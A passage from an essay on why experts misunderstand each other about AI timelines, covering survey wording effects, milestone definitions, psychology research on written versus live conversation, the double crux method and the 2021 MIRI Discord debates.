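This is odd, because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap in the first survey, which had 352 respondents, so it probably isn't a fluke of one sample.

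Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations. Respondents may not see the two as so closely connected. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then thought of a job that would be among the last to be automated. They may still have been picturing that job when they reached the main question. This would fit the idea that people answer according to the examples they have in mind, but nobody can confirm it from these results because both the wording and the preceding questions differed between the two groups.

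Grace and colleagues titled this discussion "Framing effect of HLMI vs FAOL" in their 2024 preprint, using the initials of the two milestones. The journal version replaces "Framing effect" with "Differences", which is more careful because the gap is a framing effect only if both groups were forecasting the same event.

A cleaner comparison kept the milestone the same and changed only how the question was asked. Half the respondents received probabilities, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take to reach them. The other half received numbers of years and estimated the probabilities. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 17 years away when respondents estimated years and 34 years away when they estimated probabilities. Two forecasters with the same definition and similar beliefs could therefore appear to disagree by 17 years because they were asked in different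 ways.

Wording doesn't account for all the disagreement, however. Individual researchers who forecast the same milestone still gave a very wide range of dates.

The same abbreviation can also mean different things in different surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which covers a 2019 survey, also gives forecasts for "HLMI", but there it stands for "human-level machine intelligence". Machines reach it when they can collectively outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. That is a much lower bar than every task, and the machines don't have to be cheaper. Grace's survey was repeated in 2024, and in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods described the results as "coming soon".

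### The argument over three scenarios

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It asked the panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for reality. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow".

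Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), objected that even the slow scenario was "extremely aggressive". Bouchard took it to mean that AI would largely automate the work of software engineers, novelists and travel agents, among others, and would occasionally solve difficult problems in new ways. Someone who expected much less had no scenario that matched their view. The three scenarios might also have suggested to respondents what range of answers was reasonable.

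The Institute argued that its respondents were sophisticated and that the question asked only for the best match, so a forecaster who expected very little could still choose "slow". Benjamin Tereick, who doesn't work there, also defended the survey, though he agreed that an option below all three scenarios might have improved it. He read the slow scenario as AI doing some of the tasks in those jobs without replacing the people. Bouchard thought the same paragraph described a different sort of AI.

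Tereick also thought that if the slow scenario had seemed wildly optimistic to the experts, they would have given it more than 28%. Bouchard replied that if 95% had chosen "slow", a defender could have said that respondents had seen past the wording, so no result would count against the question. Bouchard is right that these answers can't settle the matter. The Institute could test it by giving another random group of experts the same question with a slower scenario added.

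Bouchard also pointed to a 2023 survey on existential risk by the Institute, where a change of wording shifted estimates by a factor of 750,000. A ratio that large is possible only when one of the two answers is tiny, so we can infer little from it about how far a forecast for 2030 might move. But it shows that careful survey designers can badly misjudge the effect of their wording.

The Institute also made a clear mistake in presenting the results. It wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts had predicted what share of the panel would choose that description. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal set out the difference. Suppose Gita is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Hugo thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone chooses it, and a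 77% chance that nobody does. Both would answer 23%, but Gita thinks "rapid" has no chance of being the most popular choice, while Hugo thinks it has a 23% chance.

One forecaster who had taken the survey admitted to misreading the question in the same way, and called this decent evidence that it was too confusing to be useful. The Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction, and its report and announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now give 23% as the share of panellists the average expert expects to choose "rapid". The Institute kept the scenario, and in spring 2026 it asked the panel for timelines to "rapid AI progress". This question is better for sceptics because they can answer with a late date.

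### "Short" and "long"

People also describe timelines as "short" or "long" without saying compared with what. In an older forum exchange, one participant had treated anything over twenty years as long. Another objected that this presented a personal view as the consensus. The most thorough investigation available, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, had a median about 35 years away, and surveys of machine learning researchers gave even later dates. The first participant replied that anyone who called ten years "short" was doing the same thing in the other direction, and suggested that they all use numbers instead. The other agreed. Using numbers let them correct a mistake right away, when one of them remembered Cotra's median as 2050 and the other looked it up and found that it was 2055.

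The meanings have also shifted. Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, has pointed out that before ChatGPT, "short" timelines meant something like ten to twenty years. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years, so someone could have moved from the "short" camp to the "long" one without changing their forecast.

### Would strict definitions help?

Comparing dates doesn't help much if people are forecasting different events, so an obvious remedy is to define the event precisely. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed that year. Because all three answered the same question, readers could compare the forecasts directly and see that they overlapped a good deal despite very different medians. A precise definition also lets people check the forecasts later.

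But it makes the last 1% very important. Suppose that 2% of remote jobs need a human because someone has to take legal responsibility, or because clients want to deal with a person. On one reading of "able to replace", AI would never reach the milestone, even if it had taken over all the other remote work. Two forecasters could spend a long time arguing about those jobs, even though neither cares about them.

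Many people ask about timelines to learn something else, such as how long they have to make AI safe. They need a second forecast to get from the remote-jobs date to that deadline. A milestone such as "AI could take over from humanity" is much closer to what they want to know, but it is hard to observe. People might argue for years about whether AI had reached it, as they already do about AGI. In a 2026 forum discussion, a forecaster who used milestones of this kind conceded that they were vague, but said no precise definition would serve the same purpose.

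Benson-Tilsen has met the same difficulty with his doubts about language models. In the comments on *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a reader suggested that the best way for him to persuade people with short timelines was to specify what AI would not be able to do soon. He had already predicted that AI would not come up with many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on its own, or match existing models after training on 300 times less data.

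Benson-Tilsen saw that someone could meet even the data prediction, which sounds the most precise, without proving anything. They could train a small model on the internal activity of a large one and count only the small model's data. By that standard, he said, they might as well copy the large model and claim to have used no data at all. He expected people to accuse him of "moving the goal posts" if he objected.

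Another reader proposed a stricter test, in which an AI would have to solve over 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, without having seen any human mathematics beyond a basic set of axioms. Benson-Tilsen asked whether it could see computer-generated proofs, or research papers with the proofs cut out. If the reader meant an AI with essentially no access to human mathematics, he said, success would be "really crazy to see". After the reader clarified the rules, Benson-Tilsen said he might use the test as his standard example. But he thought it was significantly harder than what he had originally meant, so the definition made his view easier to test only by replacing it with a more extreme one. He was also much less sure what success on only 25% of the problems would show.

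He doesn't think people should have to do this before they can discuss a claim. Courts judge what a defendant intended, and people decide whether a project is worth doing, without reducing either question to a test that would settle a bet. Similarly, he wants to be able to say "you can tell that these AIs don't understand stuff" and have a conversation about it. Otherwise he has to find a small example that everyone can judge and that no AI will solve in some uninteresting way. The reader who had asked for specifics still thought he could make his predictions more detailed.

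Benson-Tilsen's defence is reasonable early in a conversation, when two people are still trying to find out what one of them has noticed, but it is weaker as a defence of a forecast. Unlike a court case, an argument about whether AI understands things has no judge or jury to give a verdict. Demski worried that people could keep redefining "creative" as whatever AI could not yet do, and so mistake what it merely hadn't done for what it fundamentally couldn't do.

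A sceptic can reduce that worry by naming the loopholes in advance, as Benson-Tilsen did with the copied model. If he had raised that objection only after someone had met his target, Demski would have had no good way to tell whether Benson-Tilsen was explaining what he had meant all along or making an excuse.

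## Why do misunderstandings last longer in slow written exchanges?

A question or two would have cleared up many of the confusions described so far. In person, someone who asks "Does your AGI have to be able to run a factory?" gets an answer within seconds. In a written dialogue the answer may take a week, and by then both people may have written several pages that depend on it. Psychologists have studied what happens when people can't check with each other as they go. Their tasks were mostly much simpler than forecasting, but their work helps explain why Benson-Tilsen found corrections so slow in his dialogue with Demski.

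### How people check that they understand each other

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that a speaker needs the listener's help to say anything successfully. In one of their recorded examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers no. Although he had spoken the whole question at the start, he hadn't managed to ask it until she understood him. They only needed to understand each other well enough to continue the conversation.

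Listeners show that they follow by nodding, saying "uh huh", paying attention or giving a reply that fits. A reply that doesn't fit is useful too. In a Marx Brothers scene that Clark and Brennan quote, a woman asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he tells her that he is very ticklish. She immediately asks where he lives instead. (He lives with his brother.)

How much effort this takes depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compared seven, including these:

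| Medium | Both present at the same time | Can hear each other | Turns stay in order | Leaves a record | Can revise before sending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Telephone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Live typed chat | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Email and letters | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A forum dialogue like Benson-Tilsen and Demski's belongs in the last row. Each of them could take a week to reply without seeming rude, and could revise his reply as often as he liked. But neither could nod to show he had understood, and asking for clarification took a message in each direction. Clark and Brennan compare changing speakers by letter to starting the conversation from scratch. Because each change takes so much effort, people try to do more in each turn, which probably helps explain why messages in written debates get so long.

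Mistakes also do more damage in slow written exchanges because they take longer to correct. One misunderstanding tends to cause another, so speakers usually correct themselves as soon as they notice a slip. A letter writer who misses a slip has to wait for the reader to point it out.

Email works well enough for simple matters. Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* describes two friends who exchange messages until both are sure of their plan to meet at a restaurant. If no reply comes, one of them may phone the other.

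Misunderstandings last longer in slow written exchanges because clearing one up takes several turns. Suppose Ana tells Ben that there is a 40% chance of AGI by 2031, and Ben doesn't know whether she means an AI that could run a factory or one that could only do office work. Ben asks, Ana answers, Ben restates her answer in his own words, and Ana confirms that he has it right. Those four turns take 40 seconds in a conversation if each takes ten seconds, but four weeks in writing if each takes a week.

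After waiting a week, though, neither of them is likely to send a message only about what "AGI" means. If each of the four messages also makes five new points, two of which depend on the word's meaning, they will have made eight such points by the time Ana confirms Ben's reading. Ben made the first two before he had any answer. They may have to go back over all eight, and some of those will need four more messages each.

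### What happens without feedback

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how people settle on names for things that don't have any. They tested eight pairs of students, with a screen between the two students in each pair. Both students had the same twelve abstract figures. One student, the director, had the figures in a set order and needed to get the other to arrange their own set in the same order. Each pair did this six times, with a new order each time.

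Directors needed an average of 41 words and 3.7 turns per figure in the first round, but only 8 words and about one turn by the sixth. One director started with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater". A pair placed 72 figures in about 25 minutes, or one every 21 seconds, and misplaced only 2% of them. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) describe a pair that went from 54 words and six turns on one figure to four words and two turns, and list other studies with the same pattern.

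Some students never agreed on what a figure looked like. One pair called a figure "your monk and my machine-gun", so both knew which card to pick up. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen and Demski could refer to the AI systems of 2025 as "LP25" even though only Demski considered them AGI.

The descriptions got shorter partly because listeners could say when they had heard enough. In a 1966 experiment, Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found that people who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their repeated descriptions less. Without feedback, speakers also took longer and described things more elaborately, presumably because they couldn't tell which details the listener still needed. Someone writing an essay has the same problem when they don't know their readers' objections.

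In *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, Clark and Krych (2004) measured how many mistakes people make without feedback. A director told a builder how to assemble ten Lego models of six to eight blocks each. Fourteen pairs could talk freely, but a barrier hid the builder's blocks from the director. Another ten directors recorded their instructions, and ten builders followed the recordings later, stopping and rewinding as often as they liked. The builders with recordings got 39% of the models wrong, compared with 5% for those who could talk to their director, and took longer over each model (245 seconds instead of 183).

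The recordings varied greatly in quality. The most accurate pair with a recording did only as well as the least accurate pair who could talk. One builder got all ten models wrong, and Clark and Krych gave the same recording to a second builder, who got nine wrong. This suggests that the instructions were at fault and that replaying them didn't help much. Similarly, rereading a forum post helps a reader who missed something, but it can't supply a detail the writer left out.

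However, the directors were improvising their instructions aloud. They could study a model for as long as they wanted first, but they couldn't edit what they said, as a writer could. Clark and Krych point out that reporters and novelists get no immediate feedback either, and readers seem to understand them. So the 39% is probably too pessimistic as a guide to careful writing.

In the Lego task, seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference, but letting the director see the builder's blocks roughly halved the building time, because the director could spot a mistake immediately without waiting for a question. The closest equivalent for two forecasters might be sharing a spreadsheet, where each can see which number the other is changing.

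In all these tasks, unlike in a dispute about AI timelines, the partners wanted the same result, had the objects in front of them or nearby, and learned afterwards from an experimenter whether they had succeeded. If Ben misunderstands what kind of AGI Ana means, no experimenter points out his mistake, and he may sincerely tell her that he understands. Checking is therefore more important for Ana and Ben than it was for the students. But part of their disagreement may need an hour's thought, and quick replies don't help with that. Clark and Brennan say that an abstract argument may be easier to read than to hear.

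### Misjudging the tone, or the person

Writers tend to overestimate how well readers will detect their tone. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, had students send one another short statements, some sarcastic and some serious, by email or voice recording. The senders expected their partners to judge nearly 80% correctly in either medium. Their partners judged about 75% correctly by voice but only 56% by email, where guessing would have scored 50%. Kruger and colleagues think that writers "hear" the intended tone in their own heads and struggle to imagine reading the words without it.

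Later studies disagree about how serious the problem is. The Association for Psychological Science's *You're Joking* reports three studies by Monica Riordan and Lauren Trichtinger in which people were poor at judging the emotional tone of emails, even from friends. But Pollmann and Roos's *I get u* compared senders' and receivers' ratings of everyday text messages and of emails from work or study, and found that people read the tone correctly. The results may differ because Kruger and colleagues asked for sarcasm, and at least one of Riordan and Trichtinger's studies asked people to write an email that would evoke a set emotion. People writing everyday messages can leave out a joke that might be misread.

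So tone probably causes only a small part of the misunderstanding between people who know each other. It may have mattered when Benson-Tilsen wrote "What do you think you see???" and Demski took it for mere disbelief. But their misunderstanding over "creative" was about what the word meant, which studies of tone don't measure.

People may also think less of an opponent they read than of one they hear. Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017), in *The Humanizing Voice*, filmed six people explaining a strong view about abortion, the war in Afghanistan or music. Nearly 300 others watched, heard or read one of the explanations and rated the speaker on qualities such as rationality and sophistication, from −3 (much less than the average person) to 3 (much more). People who disagreed with the speaker, or were neutral, gave an average rating of 0.63 if they had heard the explanation and 0.06 if they had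 read a transcript. Adding video to the sound made no significant difference.

Transcripts of speech can read badly, so the second experiment also used statements that people had typed themselves. Eight voters explained which candidate they supported in the 2016 US presidential primaries. Among people who didn't favour that candidate, the average rating was 0.71 for voice and 0.19 for text. Those who heard the voter said they found the case a little more persuasive than those who read it did (2.49 compared with 2.10, on a scale from 0 to 6). A third experiment, just before the general election, found a similar pattern in the ratings.

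People in these experiments judged a stranger from a recording of at most three minutes, without having a conversation. Schroeder and colleagues measured what participants thought of the speaker, not how well they understood the speaker's view. Benson-Tilsen and Demski already took each other seriously, so hearing each other's voices would probably have changed less for them. It could matter more to forecasters who know the other camp only from its essays.

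### Long messages and dropped points

A 2,000-word message may make fifteen points, and the reply may take up four of them. The first writer has to guess what happened to the other eleven. Perhaps the reader agreed with them, forgot them, or thought they weren't worth an answer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain that in conversation, when a listener lets the talk move on, people take it as a sign that the listener has understood. Someone who brings this habit to a written exchange may take silence as understanding, or even agreement, and then build on a point the other person never read.

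Misunderstandings can accumulate quickly. Suppose that every message creates two, and that each takes four further messages to clear up. If both people deal with all of them, eight are open at any time. If they deal with half and drop the rest, each message leaves one misunderstanding that nobody will correct. After twenty messages there are twenty of these, and the two people may not know about any of them.

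Participants could try to answer everything, but then their messages get longer. A full reply has to identify each point, respond to it and perhaps add something new. If this makes each message 20% longer than the last, an opening message of 1,000 words leads to one of about 2,500 words after five replies and about 6,200 after ten. Busy participants will start to skim. Readers also have to remember what each passage is answering, which is why Benson-Tilsen and Demski complained about threading.

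### The biological anchors exchange

Debates through published essays can be even slower. In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy shared a draft of her report on AI timelines. She estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. She used rough guides, or "anchors", from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs while growing up, or that animals' nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computation.

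Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, published a long response in December 2021, over fourteen months later. He called timelines inspired by biology "the trick that never works". He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody should conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power differently, and he thought they also use computation differently.

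Yudkowsky wrote much of his response as an imaginary dialogue, in which one character spoke for Open Philanthropy. This let him answer likely replies without waiting months for real ones. But he had to guess what Open Philanthropy would say, with no real replies to correct him when he guessed wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied about three weeks later. They disagreed partly about what the report was for. Yudkowsky had worried that a huge, careful report full of alternative calculations would make readers trust its numbers more than they should. Karnofsky wrote that if people had short timelines for unrelated reasons, he didn't think the report gave them an argument for changing their minds.

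A reader commented that the two men seemed to have different beliefs about who would, or should, update their views after reading such a report, and asked what effects it was meant to have. Karnofsky replied that it was meant as a tool for making debates about timelines more concrete. He said it had lengthened his own timelines but might have shortened other people's.

The short question got a clear answer, but the exchange came more than fifteen months after Cotra had shared the draft. An earlier answer wouldn't have satisfied Yudkowsky, who thought the biological comparisons gave very little information about when AGI would arrive, but it might have helped him and Karnofsky get to that disagreement sooner.

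In August 2022 Cotra published an update that moved her median forecast earlier, to about 2040, partly because she now had a somewhat lower bar in mind for transformative AI. Anyone comparing her two forecasts therefore had to allow for a change in the event she was forecasting as well as in the date.

### The critique of *AI 2027*'s timeline model

The written exchange about *AI 2027* moved faster, and more of it was about things outsiders could check. Lifland and others published the model behind its timelines, including the code, in April 2025. That June, the blogger titotal, who later explained the error in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, published a long critique of the model.

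In one version of the model that titotal criticized, the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 5 months, the second takes 4.5, the third takes 4.05, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take only 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months in total. So after 50 months, AI in the model can handle tasks of unlimited length, whatever length it started from.

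This makes the forecast surprisingly insensitive to how good AI is today. An AI that can handle one-hour tasks needs 11 doublings to reach tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year, and these take 34 months. An AI that can handle only one-second tasks needs 23 doublings, but these take just 46 months. The second AI starts out thousands of times worse but reaches that level only a year later. If every doubling took five months, it would be five years later.

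Lifland replied in the comments within days, on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. He agreed that titotal had found a few mistakes and some unclear explanations, said they would fix most of them, and offered a $500 bounty in thanks. He still thought AI could plausibly match the best human coders by 2027. He first wrote that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but later edited the comment to say that the resulting changes plausibly would. The group published a new model at the end of the year.

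This written exchange corrected errors fairly quickly, but it didn't settle whether to expect this kind of acceleration. Lifland and his colleagues had theoretical reasons to think longer tasks would become easier to master, but titotal thought those reasons were too weak to support the model.

### What writing does better

That critique would have been hard to make in a live conversation, because titotal had to read the code, run it with different assumptions and compare the results with the published description. Readers could then check his work, and Lifland could look into each objection before deciding whether to accept it.

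Speakers have much less time to think than writers. Clark and Brennan note that even a brief pause can make someone seem to have finished or dropped out of the conversation, so speakers often have to start before they have worked out what to say. According to Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, a listener who admits to not following may offend the speaker or look incompetent, which encourages listeners to let things pass or even pretend to understand. A reader, by contrast, can reread a difficult paragraph without anyone knowing. Fox Tree and Clark (2013) add that speakers may have to discuss distractions, such as background noise, that they could otherwise ignore.

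Writing also leaves an exact record, which would have settled what Benson-Tilsen had said about "high confidence". A recording would have settled it too, but text is easier to search and quote. Outsiders can also join a written exchange, as the reader did who asked Karnofsky about the purpose of Cotra's report.

These advantages matter most when people disagree about something they can point to, such as a formula or a sentence. They help less when one person is using a familiar word in an unfamiliar way and neither has noticed. Clark and Brennan suggest that people may save effort by switching to a different medium to repair a misunderstanding. For example, two forecasters could write out their arguments and have a ten-minute call whenever one of them can't restate a point to the other's satisfaction.

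### The "hyperphone"

Benson-Tilsen has proposed a "hyperphone", software for complex conversations. It would let people talk asynchronously in many branches, perhaps by text or recorded speech, so that they could follow one point in depth and still find their way back to the others. If he and Demski had used something like this, Demski's suggested double crux could have had its own branch, where both would have seen that it was still unanswered.

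*Magic of synchronous conversation*, a forum post written in response, welcomes the idea, especially for larger groups, but argues that something would inevitably be lost, because people talking live get some kind of response within a second or two. Small interjections and changes of expression show whether the listener is surprised, has understood or is ready to reply. Clark and Krych's Lego experiment supports part of this argument, since builders made far fewer mistakes when they could respond to the director.

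The post also suggests that people can predict a listener's reaction better when the listener is present. Its example is a pupil who is stuck on a problem, walks up to ask the teacher, and suddenly thinks of the answer. Many people will recognise this, but it is only an anecdote. Yudkowsky was predicting his opponents' reactions when he wrote lines for them, with no one there to correct him.

A commenter on the post had found that video calls recover much of this feedback once two people are used to them. The commenter also liked tree-shaped argument maps, provided that people can collapse the branches so that minor points don't permanently take up space.

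Branches would make it harder to lose a point, but they wouldn't shorten the four weeks that Ana and Ben need to agree on what she means by "AGI". They might add to the backlog, because opening a new branch is easier than finishing an old one.

Benson-Tilsen had some trouble explaining the hyperphone in writing. One reader complained that his essay never defined the word, and suggested defining it as "the ability to branch in conversations". Benson-Tilsen replied that this phrase gave nobody a reason to want a hyperphone and wouldn't guide anyone trying to build a good one. He said people sometimes saw the point after he explained it well enough and then had a complex conversation with them, though he had tried this with only about three to five people.

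## What do a moderator and a search for cruxes add?

Partway through their dialogue, Benson-Tilsen suggested to Demski that they bring in a moderator, but they carried on without one. When Demski proposed a double crux about whether "the important stuff" was within reach, a moderator could have kept both men off new subjects until Benson-Tilsen had answered. The moderator could then have asked each man what he took "the important stuff" to be, had each restate the other's answer, and written down whatever they agreed on. A moderator doesn't need to know more about AI than the participants do, but does need to follow them closely enough to notice when a question has gone unanswered.

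A moderator can keep people on one question, but someone still has to find a question worth staying on. Double crux is a method for doing that.

### How double crux works

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) developed double crux for its workshops on reasoning. Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, explained it with an argument about school uniforms. One person thinks that pupils should wear them (claim A) and the other disagrees. They look for a second claim, B, that they also disagree about, such that the first person would give up A on learning that B was false and the second would accept A on learning that B was true. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes.

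If both people accept that A is true exactly when B is true, they can stop arguing about uniforms and investigate B. Sabien counts finding B as a success even before it is settled, because the two now agree on what the answer depends on. Ideally, B is more concrete than A. If B is still too abstract to check, they look for a claim C beneath it, and continue until they reach something they can research or test.

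CFAR taught the search in five steps. Here is how Ana and Ben, the imaginary forecasters, might follow them:

1. They find a disagreement, which can be a difference in confidence. Ana gives AGI by 2031 a 40% chance and Ben gives it 5%.
2. They operationalise it. They agree to count as AGI any AI that could do 99% of the fully remote jobs that exist in 2026.
3. They look for cruxes, first separately and then by comparing lists. Both have written something about long projects, so they agree on a wording: by the end of 2028, an AI will complete at least half of a chosen set of month-long software projects without help.
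4. They check the crux by imagining that it has turned out true, and then false, and asking themselves whether their forecasts would really change. CFAR calls this step "resonate".
5. They repeat the process, starting from the crux.

Sabien's example treats beliefs as simply true or false, but forecasters can do the fourth step with probabilities. Suppose Ana and Ben give these answers:

| | Chance that the crux is true | AGI by 2031 if it is true | AGI by 2031 if it is false | AGI by 2031 overall |
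|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Ben | 8% | 50% | 1% | 5% |

Ana's overall probability of AGI by 2031 is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, and Ben's is 0.08 × 0.5 + 0.92 × 0.01, or about 0.05. They are 35 percentage points apart now, but will be 9 or 10 points apart once they know how the software projects went. If Ben adopted Ana's 60% for the crux and changed nothing else, his overall probability would rise to about 30%. Their disagreement about the crux therefore accounts for roughly 25 of the 35 points.

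When Ana and Ben repeat the process, they might find that Ana expects training on short tasks to make AI better at long ones, and Ben doesn't. Researchers could start testing that now, so the two don't have to wait until 2028 to make progress.

### When the search fails

Ana and Ben were lucky to have similar entries on their lists. CFAR admitted that finding cruxes was the weakest part of its teaching and involved "some form of magic" that the instructors hadn't pinned down. The later handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is still marked "Preliminary/tentative" and mentions a separate class on finding one's own cruxes that people were supposed to take first.

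Some beliefs have no single crux. Sabien describes someone with eight reasons for a belief, any five of which would be enough. That person could lose three without changing their mind, so an opponent could spend an hour refuting one and see no effect. In such cases, Sabien advises saying that there is no single crux and carrying on in whatever way seems best. Timeline forecasts are often like this, because many small considerations each move the date by a year or two.

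Two people can also agree on a crux that is too vague to test. If Benson-Tilsen and Demski had agreed that everything depended on whether AI could be "creative", they would not have had a real double crux. CFAR therefore recommends defining terms first, attaching numbers to them and writing down the exact claim. The exchange also succeeds if clarifying the terms makes the disagreement disappear.

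The method is also demanding, because its users should be willing to find out that they are wrong, assume good faith, believe that the question has an answer, and be curious about it. When only one of them knows the method, a request to discuss "underlying reasons" can sound like a trap. Two people who meet all these conditions might do well with almost any method. A commenter on *Double Crux* suspected that the crux itself contributed little, and that people benefited mainly from having something to do other than try to win. Sabien's essay can't settle this, since it describes workshop experience without measurements and asks readers for anecdotes.

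It also describes a three-person version, in which whoever is least active at the moment listens for places where the other two are talking past each other and explains what each one means. In 2021 a moderator did much the same in a series of long debates about AI.

### The 2021 conversations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, set up Discord channels so that he could argue with people less pessimistic about AI. In the first conversations, he and Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, typed to each other live while Nate Soares of MIRI moderated and a few others watched. Their first two sessions, on 5 and 8 September, lasted about three and four hours, excluding breaks. Christiano, Cotra, Karnofsky and others joined later, and the last log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), appeared the following March.

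Most of the series was about how hard it would be to make powerful AI safe and how suddenly such AI would arrive, so it bears on timelines only indirectly. Ngo thought AI might help solve the alignment problem before it became dangerous, because an AI trained to do research might have little tendency to pursue goals in the world. Yudkowsky thought research ability and the pursuit of goals were too closely related for this to happen by default. He compared the idea to training an AI to drive red cars and expecting it to be unable to drive blue ones.

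Soares mostly stayed out of the way but stepped in at useful moments. Early in the second session, Yudkowsky was explaining at length why people failed to grasp his ideas. Soares suggested returning to the debate and pointing out this problem whenever it came up, and both debaters agreed.

Later that day, Yudkowsky argued that humans had acquired the ability to build nuclear power plants as a by-product of evolving to make handaxes and outwit one another. Ngo objected that this depended on having to "learn new goals every generation". Yudkowsky replied "Huh???", and within the same minute Soares suggested that Ngo meant the genetic bottleneck, the idea from their first session that genes can't pass on what parents know, so each child has to learn it again. Ngo confirmed this a minute later, clearing up a misunderstanding that could have taken weeks to resolve by letter.

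Soares also asked Ngo to restate Yudkowsky's view when Ngo seemed to think that Yudkowsky was talking only about the most advanced AI possible. The restatement revealed a different misunderstanding. Ngo wrote that, on Yudkowsky's view, an AI able to solve very difficult problems "will need to" search for solutions in a very general way. Yudkowsky replied that very little was strictly necessary, but that the first such AI people managed to build would probably work like that. Seventeen minutes after making the request, Soares said he now thought that the misunderstanding he had feared hadn't occurred.

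At the end of the session, Soares chose one of Ngo's remarks as the starting point for the next one. Ngo had said that Yudkowsky relied too heavily on one abstract idea, and that he had made the same mistake in an earlier debate. Soares wanted Yudkowsky to understand this criticism well enough to paraphrase it to Ngo's satisfaction, and the two began their next conversation with it.

Ngo called the interventions "well-timed and useful", and said that he had a much better outline of Yudkowsky's views, though not the details. Yudkowsky understood Ngo's views less well. When Ngo asked him to summarize them, Yudkowsky wasn't sure he could do so without caricature. In a later session, Soares had to restate what Ngo was asking for, and in his exchange with Soares, Yudkowsky still said that he didn't understand "Richard's exact model".

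One reason is that Ngo spent much of the debate asking about Yudkowsky's views and only wrote up his own case on 25 September, almost three weeks after they began. Yudkowsky had also prepared guesses about where Ngo would get stuck, while Ngo had prepared questions, so Yudkowsky often seemed to be avoiding Ngo's questions. Yudkowsky later thought it would have looked better if both had begun by stating their positions. In a later chat, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, he said that they had been "very much winging it".

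A moderator could have fixed that with an agenda, but would have had more trouble with another obstacle. Yudkowsky believed that explanation alone couldn't convey his main point. He thought people would need something like homework exercises to see it, and he hadn't worked out what the exercises were. Benson-Tilsen had a similar difficulty when he was hinting at something he couldn't yet describe. Asking a listener to restate the idea doesn't help much if the speaker thinks the listener could repeat every word and still miss it.

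### What the summaries revealed

Ngo wrote summaries between sessions, and Yudkowsky's corrections to them show how a careful listener can still misstate someone's view. Ngo wrote that alignment techniques "will not be good enough". Yudkowsky said this sounded like giving up, and they changed it to a claim about "our current trajectory". Ngo also called one idea "the core concept" that people failed to grasp, and Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a".

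The second correction was part of a pattern. Yudkowsky said he was puzzled by how often Ngo treated Yudkowsky's latest point as "the Key Thing". He explained that he raised ideas because the person he was talking to was stuck on them, and that he would have raised different ones with someone else. Ngo replied that he had emphasised one thought experiment because Yudkowsky had described a similar one as a turning point in his own thinking. The inference was reasonable but wrong. People looking for a double crux could easily make the same mistake, since the point they spend longest on may matter to only one of them.

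The logs were also hard for readers to follow. On 18 September, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, sent the debaters his notes on how the debate came across. In the follow-up discussion with Bensinger and Yudkowsky, he wrote that the debate branched in so many directions that it probably needed "a strong distillation step" before publication.

His notes were a start on that. Tallinn described Yudkowsky's view in his own terms, as a pit that AI falls into once it gets close enough to the edge. Yudkowsky replied that this combined two separate claims: that an AI well above human level could improve itself into a superintelligence, and that AI might start improving very fast before that, just from more training. By the next day they had agreed to use the words "slide", "edge" and "fall" to distinguish the claims. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, also summarized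 the debate. The participants discussed his summary in the final log, and Shah (2022) published a revised version in a newsletter.

The conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky had similar strengths and weaknesses. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, as most important technologies had, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump. They agreed that they differed partly over whether AGI would be more like a single innovation or a whole industry. They also made progress on estimating how far DeepMind's best Go program had been ahead of the previous trend. Christiano first estimated about six years. Yudkowsky questioned the unit he was using, and after more calculation Christiano's best guess was about ten years.

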